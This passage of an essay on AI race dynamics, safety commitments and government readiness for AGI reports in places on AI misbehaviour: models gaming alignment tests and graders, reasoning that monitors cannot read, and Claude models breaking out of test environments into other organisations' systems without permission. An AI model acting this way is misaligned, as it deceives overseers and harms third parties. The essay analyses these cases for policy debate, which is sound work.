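Where researchers do know the steps, they can move quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method that would find at least as many ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The time that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations,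 about a 40-fold improvement, though they still found some weakness in every system they tested, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Both examples concern people misusing a model, where testers can count the hours or the successful attacks. Alignment has no comparable measure, because a model that does well on an alignment test may be aligned or may have learned what the test rewards. Scores that rise over a year could therefore reflect substantial progress or very little.

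Models also change while researchers study them. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk by 10% if models stayed the same, but that year's new models are harder to oversee and raise it by 15%. The risk would end the year 3.5% higher. If developers paused capability gains for that year, the risk would fall by the full 10%. Amodei made much the same argument in September, when he called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

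When to launch AGI should depend on the risk of AGI itself, and perhaps AGI was never going to write its reasoning down. If so, AISI's results on the loss of monitorability mean that the risk was always higher than people who relied on written reasoning had supposed, not that safety research went backwards in 2026. In Bostrom's model, a higher starting risk with the same rate of progress calls for a longer wait.

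This evidence is not enough to estimate the rate of safety progress, but the rate appears to be above zero. Researchers now have a way to detect when a model is trying to please its grader, a measured example of what happens when penalties are applied to a model's reasoning, and a tool that reveals some of what a model does not say. The argument for hurrying because alignment is unsolved is strongest if safety research makes no progress.

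Later developers would inherit this knowledge, so the evidence on technical skill is against the claim that the current generation is best placed to build AGI. The exception is if later developers stop building AI from human writing, as Forethought thought they might, and today's lessons no longer apply.

### Does the research need stronger models?

Altman replies that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so a halt would leave them with little to study. The o3 experiment gives his argument some support. A researcher with only the early snapshot would have found a 16-point gap and might well have decided to study something else. The gap reached 78 points only after further training. Problems with unwritten reasoning have also grown as models have become more capable, so a halt in 2023 would have kept researchers from seeing much of what now worries them.

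But much of the most informative work of 2026 used old or small models. OpenAI had o3 by the spring of 2025, more than a year before Højmark and colleagues published their results. Google's finding came from a small run, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on two of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models as well as on Opus 4.6. Developers have built capable models faster than anyone has understood them. If they stopped today, researchers would still have Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra to study, probably for years.

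Altman's point was therefore a better objection to a halt in 2023 than it is now. It would become stronger again if researchers had nothing useful left to learn from today's models, and some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than people. Even then, researchers would need time to study each new model before the next replaced it. OpenAI had already reached GPT-5.5 by the time the o3 results came out.

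## What does competition do to a careful developer?

A developer that wants more time to study its newest model has to delay the next one, and it may lose its lead if its rivals don't wait. To keep up with them, it has to give up some of the care that made people want it to build AGI in the first place. Premise 4 holds only if the developer can keep up without giving up much of that care.

### Two teams in a race

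*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.9, there is a 10% chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

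Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows how able it is. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If one team lowers its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68%. Its AI would then work only 80% of the time, but its chance of winning with an AI that works is still higher than before, at about 54%. Everyone now faces a 14% chance of disaster.

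The other team can make the same calculation, so both keep cutting until each reaches a safety of 0.5. At that point, cutting another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point. Only half of those extra wins would produce a working AI, so the team would gain half a point. But its AI would also be one point more likely to fail in the half of races it already wins, so it would lose the same half point. Neither team gains by moving, so they stay there with a 50% chance of disaster. Both were better off at full safety, where each had a 50% chance of ending up with a working AI instead of 25%, but neither could stay there while the other cut.

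For *n* teams with enmity *e* that do not know their own ability, the level of safety they settle on is

*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know more. With *µ* at 1, these give the following chances of disaster.

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
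| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely here because each team is less likely to win, and a team that expects to lose has less reason to be careful. This doesn't hold when ability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

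Knowledge raises the risk because a team has a reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads with a rival close behind. When every team knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.1 ahead, with an enmity of 1, therefore has a safety of 0.1 and takes almost no precautions.

This bears on OpenAI's and Anthropic's decision to publish training figures. Both companies already had a fair idea of their own abilities, so the relevant comparison is between teams that know only their own abilities and teams that also know each other's. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, learning each other's abilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. But if enmity is 1 and *µ* is 2, so that ability matters more, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams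 to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

These percentages are not forecasts. They also rest on the optimistic assumption that a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. If even the best precautions left a 20% chance of disaster, the two teams in the first example would face a 60% chance instead of 50%.

Enmity is also a fair measure of how strongly a developer believes that nobody else should build AGI. Two teams that don't know their abilities take every precaution at an enmity of 0.5 and only half of them at 1. So a developer convinced that AGI would be a disaster if anyone else built it will be less careful in a race than one who thinks its rivals would do nearly as well.

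### When everyone is the careful one

Competition can make developers less careful even without enmity. Suppose two developers care only about AGI being safe, and each would be happy for the other to build it safely. With *µ* at 1, both should take every precaution. But suppose each wrongly believes that the other has a safety of only 0.4. Each now wants to win so that the safer AI gets built, and each one's best choice is a safety of about 0.73. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 27%, although both developers are sincere and neither was careless to begin with. Each can also point to the other's reduced precautions as proof that it was right to worry.

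In this example, inspection would solve the problem. If each developer could see that the other's safety was really 0.73, both would do best to return to full safety. So learning how careful a rival is can help even when learning how capable it is would make things worse.

The history of the leading companies looks similar. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. In 2021 a group of its former staff, worried about safety among other things, founded Anthropic. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but each also added another team to the race, and a third group could start a company for the same reason.

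Developers can also cause a disaster without competing, because they disagree about the danger. Suppose ten careful developers each judge honestly whether their system is safe to launch, and each has a 10% chance of being badly overoptimistic. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them launches a dangerous system, compared with 10% for a single developer. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A developer that is the only one willing to launch should therefore take that as a sign that it may be wrong.

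### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. Under it, the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise.

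Part of Anthropic's (2026) explanation was that it often could not tell when a model had crossed a line. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and no single company could put some safeguards in place alone. The strictest security standard defined by RAND, an American research organisation, is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and RAND considers it "currently not possible".

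The main reason was competition. Williams and Freund summarise the company's argument in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old promise had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could force a pause.

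Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to maintain some of them whatever its rivals do. It now presents many of the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Its old policy started from a high standard that it could lower if competitors did not match it, while the new one starts from a lower standard that it will raise if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. It also publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, an assessment of the overall risk from its models.

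Even in the 2023 policy, the old promise had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they would rather a company were honest about its limits than maintain a promise it would not keep. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that something was seriously wrong, whereas a report that the risk is too high, published alongside the model, would attract far less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change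 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, they add, Anthropic ought by its own logic to push harder for regulation.

Later revisions were smaller. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), version 3.1 clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2 lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request outside reviews of the risk assessments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current at the start of December.

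Anthropic's defenders say it honestly replaced a promise it could not keep with several that it can. Critics say that, as opponents of racing predicted, it made a promise when the danger was distant and withdrew it, citing its rivals, as the danger approached. Both readings can be true. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone was not viable, then competition does limit how careful it can be. That makes the change easier to forgive, but it is also evidence against premise 4.

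The company has since shown that it can still exercise some caution. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that when the company put off its next model by six weeks, it also moved more than 100 technical staff away from the teams that advance its models. It had made no promise that required either step. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors did not seem to think that a six-week delay would ruin it.

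That fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. A company near the front can accept a delay of six weeks, but it is much less clear that it could accept a delay of a year. Fixing a serious flaw in an almost finished AGI might take that long.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise that would have dealt with the race more directly. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

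In the model, keeping OpenAI's promise would remove a team just when the race was most dangerous. The promise also went further than Anthropic's promise to pause its work because of its own safeguards, since OpenAI would have helped someone else to win.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not offer to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported this as a decision to no longer step aside. The charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June, so the company seems to have dropped the promise without formally withdrawing it.

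The clause might be hard to apply even if OpenAI still meant to honour it. If the shortest recent forecasts are right, more than one company may have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was closer to AGI than it was and careful enough to deserve help. A company that considers itself the most responsible developer will rarely reach that conclusion.

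Altman does have a principled reason for not wanting a single winner. He has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and says nobody should have the ring. He and his colleagues write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Armstrong and colleagues' model omits this danger. Merging five companies into one might remove the pressure to cut corners, but it would also give the people who ran that company enormous power, and outsiders would have no rival product to turn to.

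### Countries in the same position

The argument is similar for countries, except that no higher government can make them keep their promises. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers for the United States in racing China to superintelligence. It might lose. The race might start a war, for example if one side feared that the other would soon be able to disable its nuclear weapons. Or the winner might lose control of its own AI.

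They also doubt that China is racing. At least in public, they write, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, and there is not yet the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story about a race.

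Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and Chinese companies are certainly trying to build better models. But a company that wants to sell a good model is different from a state that is prepared to take great risks to reach superintelligence first. If Americans confuse the two and speed up, China may feel it has to follow, which would create the race that Americans mistakenly thought had already begun.

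The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the danger of misalignment is a reason for America to hurry. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and can negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States finished, that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home, and that the government might not use its lead for safety when the time came. In the model, too, a bigger lead increases safety. But the country has to hurry to get that lead, and if its rival hurries too, it may have taken the extra risk without gaining a lead.

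Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), arguing that the beliefs that make a country want to race also make racing a mistake. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a rival has good reason to attack before the country finishes building it. Losing control of something that powerful would also be catastrophic, and a government that kept control could overpower its own citizens. They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same.

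Some invented scores show how this works. Each number is how good the result is for one country, out of 100.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 80 | 10 |
| Race | 60 | 30 |

A country does better to race if its rival is racing, but to hold back if its rival holds back, because a country that races alone may still lose control of its own AI. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will too. Governments that want to avoid a race should therefore give each other reasons to believe that they will hold back.

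Now suppose the country is sure it could control a superintelligence, so that racing alone scores 90. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, even if the country trusts the rival to hold back. The case for a national race is therefore strongest for people who think alignment is nearly solved. Someone who thinks it is unsolved should be more willing to hold back, provided the rival can be persuaded to hold back too.

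### The atomic bomb

"The Manhattan Trap", by Katzke and Futerman, takes its name from the American project to build the atomic bomb. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues mention.

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and many scientists joined for that reason. In November 1944, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that German scientists were nowhere near building one. The project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb that July.

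The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not building one. He later wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave him for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

That war was a real reason to continue the project, but it was not the reason that had persuaded many of the scientists to begin. By the time the original reason disappeared, the government had spent a fortune, the work was close to success, and other reasons were easy to find. Developers who race because of China could end up in the same position if China turned out to be far behind.

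The bomb is also a test case for what a lead can achieve. In 1946 the United States, still the only country with atomic weapons, proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and in 1949 it tested a bomb of its own, with help from spies who had worked at Los Alamos. The United States had a four-year lead and tried to negotiate from strength, much as Aschenbrenner recommends for AI, but it got neither an agreement nor a lasting monopoly.

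### If rivals will not stop

A careful developer can accept all of this and still refuse to leave the field. Its rivals will continue either way, so leaving would only remove a careful competitor. Anthropic's leaders have long reasoned this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that a careful company can also make the others safer. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and thinks it is a powerful counterweight to the commercial pressure to cut corners.

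Suppose three developers are equally likely to build AGI first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one wins and 40% if either of the others does, so the overall risk is 30%. If the careful developer drops out and the others do not change, the risk rises to 40%. With one fewer rival, the other two might take more precautions, as the model of Armstrong and colleagues would usually predict. But their risk would have to fall from 40% to below 30% for the careful developer's departure to reduce the overall risk.

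This is a strong argument against dropping out but a much weaker one for speeding up. Suppose the careful developer hurries, which raises its chance of winning from a third to a half but doubles its own risk to 20%. If the other two do not react, the overall risk is still 30%. If they hurry in response and their risk rises to 45%, the overall risk rises to 32.5%, and the careful developer would have done better to keep to its original pace.

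Hurrying does help if the careful developer stays almost as careful and its rivals don't react. If its risk is 15% instead of 20%, and the others' risk stays at 40%, the overall risk falls to 27.5%. So premise 4 can be true, but anyone who relies on it needs to know how rivals will respond. Amodei, whose company has more experience of this than most, writes that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

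## Are governments readier for AGI now than they would be later?

A developer that would lose too much by slowing down alone might be able to slow down if a government made its rivals do the same. Whether a government could do that depends on its governance capacity, meaning its practical ability to find out what AI developers are doing and to change it.

Suppose a company plans to launch a dangerous system in three weeks. A government that wants to stop it can fail if it lacks any one of five things. The official in charge has to know that the system exists. She needs expertise, her own or her staff's, to tell an alarming test result from a harmless one. She needs the legal power to forbid the launch, and a way to enforce the ban if the company ignores her. If a foreign rival is only a month behind, she also needs an agreement with the rival's government.

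For the argument about racing, whether governments' capacity is rising or falling matters more than how much they have now. If governments are losing capacity, that is a reason to build AGI before they lose more. If capacity is flat, waiting gains nothing on this count, and the decision depends on other reasons. If capacity is rising, hurrying means launching AGI under weaker oversight than it could have had.

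### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why governments find it hard to regulate a technology at the right time. While the technology is new, they can change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car, which decided in the early 1900s that the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

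The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from April 2021, contained no duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers had to add them while the bill was already under consideration.

AGI makes the dilemma worse, because a government that waits for proof of the worst harm may not survive to respond to it. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse. Launching AGI as soon as possible is hard to reconcile with that advice, although a supporter of racing could reply that a slow takeoff would leave more chances to correct mistakes.

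### Does danger have to come first?

Hadshar and Lintz expected regulators to act mainly on AI that already exists. If they are right, the rules would not improve during ten years without more capable AI. The rival prediction is that governments started from almost nothing and are learning steadily, so each year of delay leaves them better prepared.

Events in 2026 support the first prediction. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these disclosures with the September accord's passage on models that hack.

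A weaker apparent example comes from *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports that the White House completed its testing framework weeks after AI agents had breached companies. But President Trump had set the deadline for that framework on 2 June, so officials would presumably have finished it at about the same time even without the breaches.

Even when danger prompts rules, they arrive late. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the European Commission gained the power to fine the makers of such models in August 2026, 45 months later. If AI is now improving several times faster, as METR's analysis of OpenAI's training data suggests, another 45 months would bring far more progress. Governments therefore need time to respond after a frightening system appears, and racing shortens that time. The systems that worried them in 2026 were well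 short of AGI, so nobody has to build AGI to get their attention.

### What governments can do in December 2026

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Who enforces it? | Could it stop a dangerous launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Nobody outside the companies | No |
| US executive order on testing | No | Nobody; the NSA runs the tests | No |
| US export controls | Yes | Commerce Department | Sometimes |
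| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Its subpoenas do | FTC, through the courts | Only with a court order |
| EU AI Act | Yes | European Commission | In the EU market |
| China's rules on generative AI | Yes, for public services | Cyberspace Administration of China | In the Chinese market |

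President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Each company agreed to set up controls that monitor its models, create an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Mascellino writes that Trump called the accord morally binding and thought AI firms should police themselves.

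The accord had no deadlines until some were added in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Nobody has set a deadline for finishing the audits.

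An auditor who found something alarming would report it to the company's own board. The directors couldn't later claim ignorance, but they would break no law if they decided to launch anyway.

The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), does more to build expertise. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests to measure how well models can hack. Developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced models before release. The order states that its section on these models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

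The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the order: developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and there is no new funding. The order also concentrates on cybersecurity, whereas President Biden's 2023 order paid more attention to alignment. An NSA tester could establish that a model is very good at hacking but not whether it does what its developer intends.

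Outsiders can't easily judge the tests either. The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having independent research centres check the agency's work. In a September letter on the advocacy group ARI's website (2026), a coalition asked Trump to publish the testing framework. It was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

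### Laws in California and New York

American states have gone further than the federal government in writing binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which matters because a company may use the first AGI internally for months before releasing it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

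That gives California better information, but the state can't forbid a launch. The law may also miss some important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic used less than that for most of its 2026 Claude models. If California counts operations as Anthropic does, the law's rules for individual frontier models don't cover them, although a company that has trained even one model above that threshold still has to publish its plan.

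New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature originally passed a stronger version, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause came closer than anything else in these American laws to letting an official stop a dangerous launch, but Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to drop it.

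Congress could override both states. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily block certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes.

### The FTC and the new Congress

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies have to answer, so the commission may learn things that they would not disclose under a voluntary scheme.

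The commission's powers are better suited to acting on broken promises than to preventing future catastrophes. If a company tells the public that it tests every model for some danger and then skips the test, the commission can sue it for deception. The commission could also ask a court to block a product, but it would need to show a likely violation of consumer law, probably within the few weeks before a launch. Suing companies over broken promises can also encourage them to promise less. Before the inquiry began, Anthropic had already replaced its promise to pause.

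Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged strong legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Hearings could make Congress better informed within months, but a new legal power would probably take longer.

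### Europe and China

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the act should cover many models that SB 53 doesn't.

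The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. It can then tell the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. Of the powers in the table, these come closest to what the official with three weeks would need. But most of the duties apply to models that companies offer in Europe. If an American company trained an AGI in Texas and used it for its own research, the Commission could do little.

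China's government can already stop the public launch of an AI service in China. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The regulators worry mainly about political content, and the rules don't cover research inside a company.

A broader law may follow. In November, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* that the country's planning agency intends to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life. The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, ran an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither the plan nor the essay binds developers yet, but they suggest that the officials who would write the rules have noticed the danger.

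### A government that moved in a day

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone the same day because it could find no other way to comply, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

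So the United States can stop a launch, or at least reverse one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so it is poorly suited to a dangerous AGI. The order let Anthropic's American staff keep using the models, and a misaligned system could do damage from inside the company.

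Anthropic complained that the government had not specified the danger, but it did not object to the power itself. Its statement, quoted in AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), said "We believe the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", as long as the process was lawful, open and based on technical facts. Enforcement was strong, but the law behind it was makeshift and the evidence was secret.

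### Penalising a developer for setting limits

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another department, the Pentagon. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, then asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

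A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In August, a judge in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unlawful because it punished the company for criticising the Pentagon. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

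A customer may refuse a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, and elected governments have a fair claim to decide how their armies use a tool. But besides cancelling a contract, the Pentagon restricted what other companies could use. The majority's reasoning also creates a difficulty for safety, because developers align a model by shaping what it will and won't do, and the court accepted that their ability to do this could count as a security risk.

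The case gives racers one of their better arguments about government, which is that stronger states won't necessarily be wiser, so it would be safer for today's companies to build AGI before officials learn how to take control of it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a reason for this worry in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He thinks legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, and may fail to restrain that branch if it starts to act at the speed of AI.

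But hurrying wouldn't free the companies from the executive's power. The executive used both of these powers in 2026, and an AGI would give it a much stronger motive to use them again. Legislators could write clear limits on what the executive may demand, and judges could apply them, but both are slow. Barak also expects better policy from governments that plan ahead than from ones reacting to a backlash. On his account, the imbalance is a reason to give the slower branches more time.

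### Aguirre's case that society is not ready

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that no institution is ready for AGI on the current path. In the chapter "What happens if we build AGI on our current path?", he describes a few private companies racing each other, with little outside oversight, in a society whose core institutions are getting weaker. For each danger, such as mass surveillance or sudden unemployment, he suggests asking whether AGI would make it possible on a new scale, whether somebody would benefit from it, and whether institutions exist that would prevent it. He expects the answer to be yes to the first two questions and no to the third.

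Aguirre says developers plan either to build safeguards into their models or to release the models openly and hope for the best. Both plans leave governments to deal with the remaining problems. Safeguards don't prevent harm from uses that the developer permits, such as a company replacing all its staff with AGI. Aguirre doubts that ordinary regulation could do much about that either, and thinks people could adapt only with far more time.

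Like Katzke and Futerman, he thinks that anyone close to building AGI would invite an attack, and he adds that no existing institution is trusted enough to avoid one. This is a problem for the claim that the current generation is best placed to build AGI, even if today's developers are unusually careful, because a foreign government would have little reason to trust them.

Aguirre's argument that core institutions are weakening could support racing, because if he is right, the governments of 2040 may be worse than today's. He would answer that today's governments are already far below what AGI requires, so launching it now would only mean failing sooner. He also wrote before SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law and before the Commission could fine anyone. His pessimism about institutions in general may be right, but some have since become stronger on AI.

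### How fast capacity is changing

Governments are gaining expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute can find weaknesses in the safeguards of leading models, and the NSA now has its own tests. Governments are also better informed, because California and the EU require reports that no government received three years ago. The EU has also gained enforcement powers.

The American federal government, which matters most because it oversees most of the leading companies, has a less encouraging record. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and seventeen months later he set up a voluntary scheme for one kind of danger. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), that scheme was a weaker version of a draft he had rejected hours before he was due to sign it. Overall,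 federal capacity looks roughly flat since 2023. Officials know more about AI, and the Commerce Department has found a power it hadn't used before, but the government's legal right to information about safety has shrunk.

Agreement between states has weakened. In 2023, the 28 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration in Britain focused on AI safety. The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 emphasises voluntary, industry-led measures, according to the news site MeriTalk. At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation announced its "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Several groups have proposed a pause or a treaty, but no government is bound by one.

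An AGI launched in 2030 would need about as much oversight as one launched in 2027, and governments could probably provide more of it by then. The exceptions, described above, are a long halt that built up an overhang and a field so crowded that officials could no longer watch it. Racers are right that AI is improving much faster than any of these institutions, so governments fall further behind every year, but that is a reason to slow AI down rather than launch AGI sooner.

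Much of the expected improvement is also due soon. The accord's first audits, the RAISE Act, the new Congress and the first full year of European enforcement all come in 2027. A company that launched AGI in January would face almost none of them, but if it waited a year, officials would have time to use most of them. Another president could cancel some of this as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's order, but more of the rules are now statutes than in 2023, and repealing a statute takes a vote in a legislature.

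## Can developers build AGI quickly and still deploy it slowly?

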